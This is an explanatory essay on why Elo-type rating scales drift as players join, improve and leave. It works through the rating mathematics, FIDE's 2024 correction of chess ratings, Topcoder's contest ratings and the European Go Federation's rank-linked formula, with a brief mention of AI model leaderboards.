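# Why Elo-type rating scales drift when the pool of players changes: European Go ratings and AI model leaderboards

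## What does an Elo-type rating measure?

An Elo rating summarises how well a player has scored against other rated players. The gap between two players' ratings forecasts the result when they meet. Arpad Elo, an American physicist and chess master, devised the method around 1960 for the United States Chess Federation and later explained it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970. Variants are now used in Go, football, Scrabble and online games. Researchers also use them to compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as Cortez and Tossounian (2026) note in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*.

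A *pool* is the set of players or models whose results against one another determine the ratings. It changes as children join and improve, older players stop, and new AI models replace old ones. After enough of these changes, a rating of 2000 may stand for a different strength than it did ten years earlier. *Drift* is this change over time in the strength that a given rating stands for.

### From a rating gap to a forecast

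Take two players, A and B, and let D be A's rating minus B's. In chess a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The formula gives an expected score of 0.5 when D = 0, 0.64 when D = 100, and 0.76 when D = 200. A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.64 could mean 64 wins in 100 games with no draws, or 50 wins and 28 draws.

After the game, A's rating R moves to a new value R′:

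R′ = R + K(S − E)

Here S is A's actual score, and K, the K-factor, sets how far one result moves a rating. Elo wrote that K ranged from 10 to 32 in practice, with the low end for FIDE's experienced players and the high end for the American federation's mixed membership.

Suppose a player rated 1900 plays one rated 1800, with K = 20 for both. The favourite's expected score is 0.64. If the favourite wins, the actual score is 0.36 higher than expected, so the favourite gains 7.2 points and the underdog loses 7.2. If the underdog wins, the favourite loses 12.8 points and the underdog gains 12.8. In a draw, the favourite loses 2.8. If the favourite wins 64 games in 100 and loses 36, the gains and losses cancel, and the gap stays at 100 points on average. With a gap of 200 points, the favourite would gain only 4.8 points for a win and lose 15.2 for a loss.

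The formula looks arbitrary until one turns it into odds. Dividing E by 1 − E gives 10^(D/400), so 100 points correspond to odds of about 1.8 to 1, 200 points to about 3.2 to 1 and 400 points to exactly 10 to 1. Taking natural logarithms gives

ln(E / (1 − E)) = D / 173.7

Apart from the units, this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons, which gives each player a strength parameter and assumes that the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two players' parameters. The *scale constant*, usually written *a*, is the number of rating points in one unit of log-odds. Here it is 173.7, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, call the Elo and Bradley–Terry families of models very close mathematically. For games with only a winner and a loser, both use the same logistic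 curve to forecast results.

Elo derives that curve by assuming that odds multiply along a chain. If X is a 3-to-1 favourite over Y, and Y is a 2-to-1 favourite over Z, then X should be a 6-to-1 favourite over Z. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is why rating gaps add up. Real players may not fit this pattern. For example, Z may have a style that troubles X, and a single number per player cannot represent that exception.

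Elo's first version used a normal probability curve instead of the logistic one, because he assumed that a player's performances vary around an average according to the normal distribution. The two curves barely differ over the rating gaps that matter most. By Elo's own comparison, the normal curve gives the stronger player 0.638 at 100 points and the logistic gives 0.640, and both give 0.760 at 200. At 600 points the normal curve gives 0.983 and the logistic 0.969, so the logistic leaves the weaker player nearly twice the chance. Elo reported in his 1986 edition that both the American federation and FIDE had put the logistic formula into their computer programs.

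### Only the gaps count

The forecast depends on the two ratings only through their difference, D. A 2400 player facing a 2200 player has the same expected score as an 1800 player facing a 1600 player (example from Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*). If a federation added 300 points to every rating, all forecasts and updates would stay the same, so no number of game results could show whether the 300 points should have been added.

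The size of a point is also a convention. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that when the scale changes, the K-factor must change in proportion to keep the system's behaviour the same. For example, multiplying all ratings, the 400 in the formula and the K-factor by ten leaves the predicted results unchanged.

Elo inherited the 200-point class and the use of 2000 as a reference for the strong club player, which he described as "already steeped in tradition." He kept them because players accepted them and because he wanted enough "ballast" in the numbers to keep anyone's rating from going negative. He compared rating chess players with measuring temperature. A chess scale floats because it has no fixed points that anyone can reproduce, such as the ice point and steam point used for thermometers.

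Results within a pool determine only the differences between its members' ratings, so the overall level has to be set some other way. One way is to choose a reference player and set that player's rating to zero. Everyone else's rating then measures the log-odds of their expected score against the reference player, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out. But this doesn't solve the problem, because the reference player may improve or retire.

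### Game by game, or all at once

There are two ways to get ratings out of results, and they leave the level open in different ways.

The update rule above is *sequential*, meaning that it keeps one number per player, adjusts it after each game or tournament, and then no longer needs the old results. It is closely linked to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians fit by finding the strengths that give the observed results the highest probability, or likelihood. With a logistic curve, the slope of the log-likelihood for one player in one game is S − E, up to a constant factor, so Elo's rule moves the rating a small step in the direction that makes that game's result more likely. Szczecinski proves that this match is exact only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve, the slope has an extra factor that varies with the rating gap, though he does not think this matters much in practice.

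*Batch* fitting looks for the ratings that best fit a whole set of results at once. In the logistic case, each player's expected scores under these ratings add up to the player's actual total score, so the corrections S − E sum to zero for every player.

Elo did a version of this by hand for nine masters of the mid-nineteenth century, using 342 games from 1846 to 1862. He started all nine at 500 and used each player's percentage score to calculate how far above or below the opposition that player stood. He then used the results to recalculate the strength of each player's opposition, and repeated the process. After a few rounds the ratings began to settle. Paul Morphy was at 695 and Adolf Anderssen at 552, a 143-point gap that meant Morphy would be expected to score roughly 70 percent against Anderssen. To place the group on the modern FIDE scale, Elo then told the reader to add 2000 to each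 rating. The games determined the gap between the two players, but not the 2000 points added to both.

The example also shows a weakness of the batch method, which treats a player's strength as constant over the whole period. Elo conceded that sixteen years was too long for the figures to have a clear meaning. The assumption is much more natural for an AI model whose version does not change, at least as a claim about the model itself. For a twelve-year-old chess player it fails within months, and a sequential rating works better because it gives old results less and less weight.

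Updating ratings after each game makes them noisy. Cortez and Tossounian study an idealised pool where every player's true skill is fixed and opponents meet at random. Even there, the ratings never stop fluctuating. For a small K-factor K, the average error is at most of the order of the square root of K, so K must be four times smaller to halve that bound. But with a smaller K, ratings take longer to reach the right level. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, which uses an Elo-type rule, and found that for the vast majority of teams the ranking had not yet converged.

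Under the sequential rule, if both players have the same K-factor, one player gains exactly what the other loses. The total number of points in a closed pool then stays constant, and so does the average, even if the quality of play changes. The overall level of the ratings therefore depends on the ratings players had when they entered the pool. A batch fit does not carry over earlier ratings, so whoever runs it must set the level each time, for instance by making the ratings sum to zero or by holding one player at a fixed value.

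### Falling ratings are not the same as drift

Players often complain of "deflation" when they see ratings fall. Strictly, *deflation* is drift that lowers the rating of a player whose strength has not changed, and *inflation* is drift that raises it. Neither a pool's average rating nor one member's rating measures drift directly.

If 25 players with accurate ratings of 1400 join a pool of 100 players whose average is 1900, the average drops to 1800. It drops only because the pool now has more weak players. No one's rating has changed, every forecast is as accurate as before, and a rating of 1900 still means the same thing.

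A single player's rating can also fall for reasons unrelated to the scale, while the system is working as intended. The player may have got worse with age, had a bad month, or started with a rating that was too high and is still being corrected.

Drift can also occur while the average rating stays the same. If everyone in a closed pool except one player improves by 100 points' worth of strength, the improvers hardly gain any points, because the total is fixed, and the player who did not improve loses nearly 100. That player's rating has deflated, although the average has not changed. A test of *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed results, would not help much either once ratings had settled again, because a shift that affects everyone equally cancels out of every prediction.

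Elo saw the danger and gave administrators the task of protecting the "integrity" of the ratings, meaning that a player rated 2000 today should be about as strong as a player rated 2000 ten years ago. His simplest check was to follow the average rating of a sample of well-established players aged 25 to 40, whose strength he expected to be steady. Mark Glickman and Ken Sloan did something similar for American players aged 35 to 45, and Glickman's page *US Chess Ratings* reports that their ratings generally declined over the 1990s. Glickman calls this possible evidence of deflation. I think he is right to be cautious, because most of the people aged 35 to 45 in 1999 were not in that age group in 1990, so a change in who plays chess at 40 could explain some of the decline.

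Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for drift without assuming that the rating scale was stable. Strong chess players draw more often than weak ones, so the frequency of draws gives some indication of the level of play. In 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023, the share of draws rose from about 24 percent before the Covid interruption to about 28 percent after it. Judged by draws, a player rated 2000 after the interruption resembled one rated 2144 before it, and a player rated 1700 resembled one previously rated 1906. The median rating meanwhile fell from 1951 to 1928, which by itself would suggest that players had got slightly worse.

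They think the likely cause is the much stronger free chess software that appeared in late 2020 and helped players across the whole range to prepare. But the 144 points measure strength only if the old relation between strength and draws still holds, which can't be checked directly because the data contain results but no moves. If players had mainly learned safer openings, draws would have risen without an equal gain in strength.

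### Ranks and stones in Go

Go offers no such clue, because its games almost never end in a draw. It does have a much older way of expressing strength.

Amateur Go players hold ranks called *kyu* and *dan*. On the scale of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, a beginner starts at 25 kyu and moves down to 1 kyu while improving, then from 1 dan up to 8 dan. Professionals have a separate set of dan ranks.

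In Go, the players take turns placing stones on a board, and these ranks determine how many extra black stones a weaker player can place before White's first move. This *handicap* is usually one stone for each rank of difference, with a maximum of nine. In an example from the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System*, a 10 kyu playing an 8 kyu puts two stones on the board first. When the players are one rank apart, Black gets no extra stone, but White's compensation for moving second drops from 6.5 points to 0.5. If the ranks are right, each player should then win about half the games.

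So a gap in Go strength can be measured in stones as well as in win rates. Chess has no equivalent. Masters used to give a pawn or a knight as odds, but Elo wrote that theory could not convert such odds into rating points, and that measuring their value would take a huge number of controlled matches. Go players routinely play the handicap games needed for such a measurement. If two players are 300 points apart on a scale with 100 points per rank, a handicap of about three stones should make their game roughly even. If it repeatedly fails to, the scale has stretched or shrunk. This is why the European Go Database, which computes Europe's official ratings on such a scale, accepts handicap games.

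Handicap stones also measure differences in strength. If every player in Europe improved by one rank overnight, the proper handicaps between them would stay about the same. A player's chance of beating someone one rank stronger in an even game gives a slight indication of level, because stronger players are more consistent. The database's formula puts that chance at about 38 percent for a 20 kyu and only about 21 percent for a 6 dan, so a drift of half a rank would be hard to detect this way. For the level itself, Go ratings depend mostly on the ranks that players declare and associations award, and a 2 kyu in one country may be a 5 kyu in another.

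## Why do ratings drift when players join, improve and leave?

With equal K-factors, a pool's total points change only when someone joins and brings a first rating, or stops playing and takes a rating away. If newcomers bring fewer points than leavers take, the average rating falls.

### Counting the points

A pool of 1,000 players with an average rating of 1500 has 1,500,000 points in total. If 100 players with average ratings leave each year and 100 newcomers enter at 1300, the leavers take out 150,000 points in the first year and the newcomers bring in 130,000. The total falls to 1,480,000 and the average to 1480. In the second year the leavers take out 148,000 points, the newcomers again bring in 130,000, and the average falls to 1462.

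If A is the average at the start of a year, the average at the end is

A′ = 0.9A + 0.1 × 1300

After n years it is therefore 1300 + 200 × 0.9ⁿ, which gives 1370 after ten years and 1324 after twenty. The fall slows because the leavers take fewer points with them each year. It approaches 1300, the level at which leavers take out as many points as newcomers bring in.

Whether this is deflation depends on how strong the newcomers are. Suppose that nobody's skill ever changes and that all players, including the newcomers, are equally strong. Then a first rating of 1300 is too low. In the first year the 100 newcomers score better than expected from their ratings and gain about 180 points each, while the other 900 players lose about 20 each, which is deflation. If the newcomers really were 200 points weaker, the average would fall in the same way without any drift.

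The example also assumes equal K-factors, enough games for the shortfall to spread through the pool within the year, and leavers with average ratings. The last assumption understates the drop. If leavers are 100 points above average, the first-year drop is 30 points instead of 20. Ken Regan, a computer scientist and international master, gives himself as an example in his University at Buffalo course notes, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). He stopped playing with a rating of 2372, having taken more points out of the pool than he brought in.

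The fall eventually stops because the entry rating is fixed. FIDE instead calculates a newcomer's first rating from results against rated opponents. If that rating is always 200 points below the pool's average, newcomers enter at 1300 when the average is 1500 and at 1280 when it is 1480. The average then drops by 20 points every year, without limit.

### Players who improve

Suppose two players, both correctly rated 1500, play only each other, and one of them becomes 100 points stronger. That player now scores 0.64 per game on average instead of 0.5, and with K = 20 gains 2.8 points per game at first. The ratings settle around 1550 and 1450. The gap between them is correct, but the player who did not improve has lost 50 points.

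In a large pool, many opponents share the loss, so each loses only a few points to any one improving player. But a junior who climbs from 1200 to 2000 takes nearly 800 points from other players in total, and those points leave the pool for good when the junior quits. Elo thought that improving players should receive extra points, but that these "may not properly be taken from players whose proficiency is not changing" (quoted in Batty, 2026, *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*).

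One way to create the extra points is to give improvers a larger K-factor than their opponents. If the improver in the example has K = 40 and the other player K = 20, the improver gains an average of 5.6 points in the first game and the opponent loses 2.8, so the pool's total rises by 2.8. FIDE (2022) sets K at 40 for a newcomer's first 30 games, and for players rated below 2300 until the end of the year they turn 18. Most others have K = 20, and anyone who has ever reached 2400 has K = 10.

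This does nothing when two juniors play each other. If they have equal ratings, have improved equally and draw, neither rating changes. Douglas Bryson, an international master, pointed this out to FIDE and described a Scottish remedy that dates from 1976. Chess Scotland adds points to a junior's rating before it calculates the opponent's expected score, so both juniors gain from such a draw. For years, the European Go Federation used a less targeted method, giving both players a small bonus after every game.

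### Faster ratings are noisier

Suppose a player improves by one point per game while facing accurately rated opponents of about the same strength. The player's rating falls further behind their strength until it also rises by an average of one point per game. Each point of underrating then adds about 0.00144 to the difference between the actual and expected score, so the lag settles at about 1 / (0.00144K), or 35 points with K = 20 and 17 points with K = 40.

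Doubling K halves the lag in a player's rating but makes the random error about 40 percent larger. For a player of constant strength who never draws, the standard deviation of that error is about 42 points with K = 20 and 59 points with K = 40. Doubling K is worthwhile for a twelve-year-old who is improving quickly, but not for a forty-year-old who isn't.

Raising everyone's K-factor by the same proportion would not cure deflation. Improvers would still take their points from the same opponents, only sooner.

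### Wrong first ratings, floors and wrong curves

An underrated newcomer affects the pool in the same way as an improving player. Someone of 1500 strength who starts at 1300 takes nearly 200 points from opponents. If the same person starts at 1700, they lose nearly 200 points to opponents, whose ratings become inflated. If a federation underrates and overrates newcomers equally often, the effects roughly cancel.

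A rating floor usually adds points to the pool. Suppose a federation doesn't let anyone fall below 1400. If a player at 1400 loses to an equal opponent, the loser's rating stays the same while the winner gains 10 points with K = 20. Under FIDE's floor, players who fall below it become unrated. Someone who enters at 1050 and drops out at 995 leaves 55 points with their opponents. The direct effect in both cases is inflation. The level of the floor also determines who can enter, and in chess this turned out to matter more than the direct effect.

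A wrong win-probability curve changes the spread of the ratings but not their total. For example, when two players are 200 points apart, the Elo formula gives the favourite an expected score of 0.76. If the favourite actually scores 0.70, they lose an average of 1.2 points per game with K = 20, and the gap shrinks until it reaches 147. If the favourite scores 0.80, the gap grows to 241. A curve that is too steep therefore narrows the range by lowering strong players' ratings and raising weak players' ratings, while a curve that is too flat widens it.

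FIDE deliberately changes the expected-score curve with its *400-point rule*, which treats any larger rating gap as 400 points and so limits the favourite's expected score to 0.92. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, examined 199 games from 2022 and early 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and players rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5 percent (Friedel, 2025, *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*). At that rate, a grandmaster scores about 12.5 points in 13 such games. With the limit, the expected score is about 12, so a grandmaster with K = 10 gains 5 rating points. Without the limit, the expected score can be as high as 13, and in that case the grandmaster loses 5 points for the same result.

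In October 2025 FIDE (2025) removed the limit for players rated 2650 and above, partly to stop them from "farming" points in weak tournaments. The limit had made their expected scores against much weaker opponents too low, but without it those scores may be too high. Sonas thought a limit of 500 or 600 points would probably have matched the results a little better.

### Deflation in chess

In recent years, most chess players have had the opposite problem, with favourites scoring less than expected. In five years of games at standard time controls, players with a 200-point advantage scored 68 percent instead of the expected 76, according to Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*. With K = 20, the favourite loses about 16 points over ten such games. The shortfall already existed 15 years earlier and has grown since.

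Ben-Moshe and Genesove find a similar result in games from another database. At an average rating of 2000, a 200-point favourite scored 70.3 percent before the Covid interruption and 2.9 percentage points less after it.

Something must have kept pushing the ratings apart, because the favourites' shortfall grew. The shortfall looks like the result of a curve that is too steep, but if that were the only problem, the favourites would have lost points until their ratings matched their results, and the shortfall would have shrunk. Sonas also tried changing the Elo table and found that it would not help.

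He blames the formula for first ratings. Between 2010 and 2013, 46 percent of newcomers started between 1600 and 1899. Those who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, which suggests that they started too low. Those who started above 2000 lost points, even though many were probably young and improving, so the two errors mostly cancelled.

From 2015 on, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and newcomers who started in that range gained the most once they met established players. The established players who lost points to them became slightly underrated and then took points from their own next opponents, which spread the deflation up the list. In its July 2023 announcement, FIDE accepted this explanation and also blamed the low rating floor of 1000 and changes to the 400-point rule.

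FIDE calculates first ratings from as few as five games. A very bad score in so few games is partly bad luck, so low first ratings are likely to be too low. More than a decade ago, Sonas proposed adding two imaginary draws against 1600-rated opponents to every newcomer's results, to pull extreme ratings towards the middle. FIDE rejected the proposal, partly because 1600 seemed arbitrary.

### How large was it?

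Favourites would score below expectation even on a sound scale, because juniors tend to have low ratings and improve, while older players tend to have high ratings and decline. Prompted by feedback from the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja, Sonas (2023) redid the analysis with only players aged 20 to 38 in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, an earlier report with the same main title. From 2015 to 2021, this group as a whole scored exactly as expected, at 55.2 percent.

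He put these players into 200-point groups and looked at games from 2022 and 2023 between neighbouring groups below 2000. The lower-rated players were 188 to 196 points behind on average, so they should have scored 25 or 26 percent. They scored 34 percent, which corresponds to a gap of only 117 points.

Sonas then checked this another way. A player rated 200 points below an opponent should score 24 percent, so he looked for the players who scored 24 percent against opponents rated 2000. They were rated about 1700. Those who scored 24 percent against 1700-rated opponents were rated about 1390, and those who did so against 1390-rated opponents were rated roughly 1000, though he had to extrapolate the last figure. Three of these steps covered the thousand points between 1000 and 2000, which should have taken five.

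Finally, he calculated how many points each 100-point band needed for its results to match its ratings, while leaving everyone above 2000 unchanged. The lowest band, with an average rating of 1060, needed 378 more points, and the next, with an average of 1154, needed 336. The adjustment fell in an almost straight line to nearly zero at 2000, by about 38 points for every 100 points of rating. With juniors and older players included, it fell by about 42 points per 100, so age explains only a small part of the effect.

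I find the evidence for stretching convincing, but the results would fit just as well if Sonas had left the 1000-rated players' ratings unchanged and subtracted about 400 points from the 2000-rated players. He says "downward expansion" is probably a more accurate name than "deflation".

He bases his claim that ratings had fallen even at the top mainly on counts of highly rated players. Every January list from 2010 on had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, although the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. The count fell every year after 2018, to 20,088 in January 2024. The number rated 2600 or higher dropped from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023.

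The grandmaster Michal Krasenkow was not persuaded, and noted that the number of new grandmasters had hardly changed. Sonas confirmed that there were 54.5 new titles a year in both 2002–2005 and 2016–2019. But the number of players rated 2000 to 2399 had meanwhile grown from about 44,000 to 66,000, and Sonas thought that so many more strong players should have produced more grandmasters. His argument is plausible but assumes that the newcomers were as likely as earlier players to reach the top.

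The draw rates that Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied give some independent support. Judging by draw rates, a player rated 2200 after the Covid interruption resembled one rated 2302 before it. Their estimates also suggest that the scale stretched, since a 100-point gap after the interruption corresponds to a gap of only 79 points before it.

### The 2024 correction

Sonas calculated that deflation had removed about 110 million points from the standard rating list. His plan would restore about 70 million of them. Some people within FIDE preferred a milder version restoring 35 million, but FIDE chose the full plan and applied it on 1 March 2024, two months later than first planned.

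The formula that FIDE published for every player with a standard rating R below 2000 was

R′ = R + 0.4 × (2000 − R)

FIDE's correction left ratings of 2000 or above unchanged and shrank every gap below 2000 by 40 percent, keeping players in the same order. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change* that about 350,000 people gained points and nearly 70,000 did not.

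The table compares the correction with the shift that Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate from draws, but the two columns measure different things. Sonas wanted the correction to repair more than a decade of stretching relative to players above 2000, while the estimate from draws is of a change in playing strength around 2020.

| Rating | Points added in March 2024 | Shift estimated from draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
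| 1000 | 400 | – |
| 1200 | 320 | – |
| 1500 | 200 | – |
| 1700 | 120 | 206 |
| 1800 | 80 | 186 |
| 1900 | 40 | 165 |
| 2000 | 0 | 144 |
| 2200 | 0 | 102 |

The numbers in both columns shrink as ratings rise, but the draws imply that players above 2000 also needed points. Sonas agreed that ratings above 2000 were too spread out, though less than those below. He left them alone because he wanted to avoid affecting titles and professional players' ratings.

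FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) lists three further changes from the same date. The rating floor rose from 1000 to 1400. The 400-point rule again applied to every game; since 2022, a player could benefit from it only once per tournament. Newcomers were credited with imaginary draws against two opponents rated 1800.

Suppose a newcomer scores one point in five games against opponents with an average rating of 1500. Under the old rule, a score of 20 percent put the first rating 240 points below that average, at 1260. Under the wording in FIDE (2023), the two added draws give the newcomer two points from seven games and raise the opponents' average to 1586. A score of 29 percent puts the first rating 158 points below that, at 1428.

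The imaginary opponents also stay at 1800 whatever happens to the pool. If all real ratings fall by 10 points, a newcomer with five games gets a first rating only about 7 points lower. In the points account above, this is enough to stop the fall eventually, though possibly not for a long time.

### Would it cause inflation?

Krasenkow worried mainly that so many new points would cause inflation and lead to undeserved ratings and titles. Sonas replied with a simulation. He first wrote a program that started from the January 2008 rating list, processed the results since then and closely reproduced the real distribution of ratings up to 2023. He then reran the same games as if the correction had taken place in January 2017.

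The number of players rated 2400 to 2499 fell by 85 between January 2017 and January 2023. Sonas counts this period as five years of play because of Covid, so the group lost 17 players a year. With the correction, it would have grown by about 30 a year. The group rated 2600 or higher lost 42 players, but would have gained one with the correction.

He also checked one case where the correction could lead directly to a title. The correction would lift about 750 women to 1900 or higher for the first time, and he estimated that 22 to 30 of them also had the tournament results needed for the Woman FIDE Master title. Against opponents rated above 2000, the 750 had performed at a level of 1915, so their new ratings of 1900 to 1940 looked about right.

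The simulation is good evidence against a very large increase in high ratings, but weaker evidence that ratings are at the right level, because it counts how many players reach 2400 and doesn't measure how well they play. Whether 30 more such players a year reflects inflation or a correction of earlier deflation depends on how much deflation one thinks there was.

The Norwegian arbiter Otto Milvang had nearly the opposite objection. He argued that the correction would undo past deflation but not prevent more, since talented juniors would still take points from established players as they improved. He also wanted to remove the floor, because it splits players into rated and unrated and makes ratings just above it unreliable.

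Sonas partly agreed about the juniors. He said that games between two juniors with K = 40 were probably the biggest remaining weakness, and that FIDE might eventually need something like the Scottish system. He disagreed about the rating floor. In his simulations, deflation returned quickly if players could still be rated below 1400.

### Since the correction

In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, the chess blogger vladchess followed the rating lists from March 2024 to June 2025. The average rating fell by about one point a month, while about 3,500 new players joined each month. Ratings piled up at the new floor of 1400, and the rating needed to be in the top 1 percent also fell. vladchess concluded that deflation was continuing.

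It may be, but these figures don't show it. With about 420,000 players on the list, 3,500 newcomers rated 120 points below average would by themselves lower the average by one point. Adding weaker players also lowers the rating needed to be in the top 1 percent, because 1 percent of a longer list includes more people. A better test would be to repeat Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores using games played since March 2024.

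Regan tested the correction against the quality of players' moves. For games from July to December 2024, he compared their ratings with how often they played a strong chess program's first choice. He believes such measures should rise in a straight line with rating. This one followed a curve in the 2010s, but after the correction it followed a line he calls "letter-perfect".

His second measure was the average amount by which a player's moves fell short of the program's best. It had followed a straight line in the 2010s but now curved below 1800, which he thinks could be an artifact of his scaling. He is happy with the change overall. His results suggest that the spacing of the ratings has improved, at least on one measure, but we can't tell from a straight line whether the whole scale has since moved up or down.

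### Topcoder

Topcoder ran programming contests called Single Round Matches from 2001 to 2024, often with hundreds of people working on the same problems. Its rating system started newcomers at 1200, and they lost 185 points on average in their first contest. Batty designed an alternative based on Elo, with compensation for improvement built into the formula from the start, and tested it on the whole history of the contests.

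This system has three controls against deflation. The first is a participation bonus, which treats opponents as about 42 points stronger than their ratings, so someone who performs exactly as predicted gains a little. The bonus is meant to reflect the practice people do before contests. The second is an entry rating that rises by about 51 points a year, from 1200 in 2001 to about 2370 in 2024, because newcomers can train on old problems and may have experience from other sites. The third makes ratings change less for people who compete often and more for those who return after a break.

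Batty chose the size of each control by how well the system predicted contest rankings. But prediction accuracy gives little basis for choosing the entry rating. With the bonus and a fixed entry rating of 1200, the median rating was 1564 and the average prediction error was 0.7487, on a scale where 1 means a player's rank was off by a factor of two. After Batty let the entry rating rise and adjusted the other settings to match, the median was 2257, almost 700 points higher, and the error was 0.7473, about 0.2 percent lower.

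If contestants really did improve that much over 23 years, the higher ratings are correct, not inflated. Batty accepts that contest rankings alone can't settle whether they did, and describes the chosen rate of increase as one plausible solution among those that fit the data.

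## How did the European Go Federation tie ratings to ranks?

Go players already had ranks, so European Go associations could choose rating numbers to fit them. By contrast, Topcoder had no measure of skill apart from its own contests.

East Germany's Go commission tied ratings to ranks in 1989, according to Pratesi's *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*. It kept the win-probability curve from chess but set the ranks 100 points apart because that fitted the existing ranks better. Aleš Cieplý designed the system that later spread across Europe. The Czech Go Association adopted it at the beginning of 1998, and the European Go Federation made it official that November.

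Cieplý ran the ratings on his own computer and updated them monthly. In 2009 they moved to the European Go Database, which recalculates them after each approved tournament (Cieplý, 2009, *AGM 2009 Report on EGF ratings*). The formula hardly changed until 4 April 2021, when the database switched to a new one (home page, *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*). Many accounts, including Wikipedia's, still give the old values.

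### A rank every 100 points

The old scale put an average 1 dan at 2100, 1 kyu at 2000 and 20 kyu at 100. A player rated 2050 was either a weak 1 dan or a strong 1 kyu. The scale put both 7 dan amateurs and 1 dan professionals at 2700. The professional ranks are closer together, so each one above 1 dan added only 30 points, up to 2940 for 9 dan.

Go ranks would not be evenly spaced on an ordinary Elo scale. In chess, a 100-point difference means the same odds at every level, but the odds between neighbouring Go ranks depend on how strong the players are. Converting the federation's win probabilities to the chess scale gives a gap of 87 points between 20 kyu and 19 kyu, and 232 points between 6 dan and 7 dan.

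Herman Hiddema, a Dutch 4 dan, described two ways around this in *Revised European go ratings* (2017), a forum discussion. A federation can keep the Elo scale unchanged and publish a table that converts rating gaps into handicaps, or it can adjust the formula so that each rank spans about 100 points. The European federation chose the second approach, which Hiddema thought was much easier for players to use.

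In *The Go Ranking System of Robert Ryder*, Pratesi argued that any mixture of Elo ratings and handicap ranks is a compromise, because winning chances do not rise in proportion to stones. The federation's formula partly addresses this by letting the curve for winning chances change with players' strength, but this works only if the curve is right at every level.

### The formula

Let A be the lower-rated player, B the higher-rated one, and D the gap between them. The European Go Database gave their expected scores as

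SE(A) = 1 / (e^(D/a) + 1) − ε/2

SE(B) = 1 − ε − SE(A)

If the small number ε is zero, this is the logistic curve from chess with a different scale constant. Ratings change after each game as in chess, with a K-factor that the federation calls "con".

The scale constant *a* depended on A's rating and fell by 5 with each higher rank. Dave de Vos, the Dutch player who started the 2017 discussion, pointed out that the published values are linear in the rating R: a = (4100 − R)/20 (he wrote the formula for 1/a). The factor con also fell as the rating rose, but not linearly.

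| Rating | Rank | a | con | Chance of beating someone 100 points stronger | Bonus per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 kyu | 200 | 116 | 37.8% | 0.93 |
| 1000 | 11 kyu | 155 | 70 | 34.4% | 0.56 |
| 1600 | 5 kyu | 125 | 43 | 31.0% | 0.34 |
| 2100 | 1 dan | 100 | 24 | 26.9% | 0.19 |
| 2700 | 7 dan | 70 | 10 | 19.3% | 0.08 |

The win chances in the table leave out ε, which accounts for the last column.

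The constant *a* falls as ratings rise because stronger players are more consistent. Beginners make mistakes large enough to turn a game around several times, so being one stone better does not help much. Dan players make fewer such mistakes, so the better player usually keeps a small lead. A smaller *a* makes the curve steeper, so the same 100-point gap gives the favourite a higher chance of winning.

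The large con for weak players lets their ratings change quickly. A 20 kyu who beat an equal opponent gained 58 points, more than half a rank, while a 7 dan gained 5. Weak players often improve quickly. Their results also vary more, which is why the Australian Go Association's version of the system makes larger adjustments for them, according to its *AGAGoR Ratings Overview*.

Larger rating changes per game also make ratings noisier, as a large K-factor does in chess. If an 11 kyu never improved and played accurately rated opponents of similar strength, the random error in their rating would have a standard deviation of about 74 points, or three-quarters of a rank. The standard deviation would be about 35 points for a 1 dan and about 19 for a 7 dan. But an 11 kyu who improved by one point per game would be underrated by only about 9 points, compared with 17 for a 1 dan improving at the same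 rate.

Because *a* varies, odds also don't multiply exactly along a chain of players, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model they do. By the formula, a 5 dan is a 3.2-to-1 favourite over a 4 dan, and a 6 dan is a 3.5-to-1 favourite over a 5 dan. Multiplying these gives 11.3 to 1 for the 6 dan against the 4 dan, but the formula gives 10.5 to 1 because it uses the 4 dan's value of *a* for the whole gap. The 2021 formula removed this inconsistency.

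The database calculated rating changes for every game in a tournament using the players' ratings from before it began. It gave full weight to tournaments with long time limits, 75 or 50 percent to faster ones, and 25 percent to Internet tournaments, which it accepted from July 2015.

### A bonus for both players

The federation later added ε to offset the points that established players lose to improving ones. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) dates this addition to 2003 or 2004 and reports that the other parameters had not changed since the database began. According to de Vos, ε rose from 0.014 to 0.016 in 2009.

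With ε = 0.016, the two expected scores add up to 0.984, while the actual scores still add up to 1. Each player's expected score is 0.008 lower than it would be without ε, so each player gains an extra con × ε/2 points in every game, whether they win or lose. If two players rated 2100 play twice and win one game each, both finish about 0.4 points higher than they started.

Every player received the ε bonus, not just newcomers, although newcomers are one reason why a pool loses points. A 1 dan who had not improved for twenty years got the same 0.19 points per game as a twelve-year-old 1 dan on the way to 4 dan. The bonus favoured likely improvers only through con, which made it larger for weaker players.

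Accounts of how many points ε added per game differ by a factor of two. In de Vos's calculation, a 1 dan received 24 × 0.016, or 0.39 points per game. The published equations split ε between the players, which gives half as much. The forum user jlt used the halved version in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* and calculated just under 0.4 points for a 5 kyu.

At 0.19 points per game, a 1 dan who plays 25 tournament games a year gains about 5 points a year from the bonus, or one rank in roughly twenty years. According to the database, the value of ε, 0.016, was fitted to balance rating changes among dan players. It was therefore meant to stop dan ratings from drifting as a group, and choosing it didn't require measuring how fast anyone improved.

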